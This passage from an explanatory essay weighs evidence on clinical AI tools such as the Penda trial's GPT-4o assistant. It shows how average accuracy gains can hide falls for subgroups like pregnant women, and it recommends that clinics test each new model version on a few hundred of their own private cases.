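Defenders of language models can fairly say that much of this evidence is out of date. The Penda trial used GPT-4o, and its results appeared 11 months after the last patient enrolled. Agweyu and colleagues call the results a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer versions to do better. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed and can switch AI Consult to another model without rebuilding the tool. In Zhang and Coston's study, newer models almost always solved a problem that older ones solved about half the time when the request explained the setting. A wrong diagnosis by GPT-3.5 is very weak evidence about a model released in late 2026.

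Some of the older findings should last longer, because the model was not the main problem. Bean and colleagues' participants did badly with models that could name a relevant condition 95% of the time, so raising that figure to 99% would not help much by itself. At Penda, more than 90% of the red alerts that experts reviewed were already safe and appropriate. A better model could catch more errors, but clinicians would still have to act on its advice, and patients would have to get the treatment and recover.

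A higher average score is also weak evidence that a model will do better in a particular clinic. Suppose a new version raises accuracy from 90% to 95% for everyone except pregnant women, for whom it falls from 90% to 60%. If pregnant women make up 2% of the test cases, the test score rises from 90% to about 94%. In a clinic where they make up 20% of the patients, accuracy falls from 90% to 88%.

A clinic can protect itself by testing each new version of a model, before switching to it, on a few hundred of the clinic's own cases with answers its doctors have agreed on. The doctors have to include the emergencies that matter most and keep the cases private so that they don't end up in a model's training data. If a version makes no dangerous errors in 300 independent cases, its rate of such errors could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. A 1% rate would mean ten dangerous errors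 a day in a chain with 1,000 daily visits, so the clinic would also need to keep checking the model's advice after the switch.
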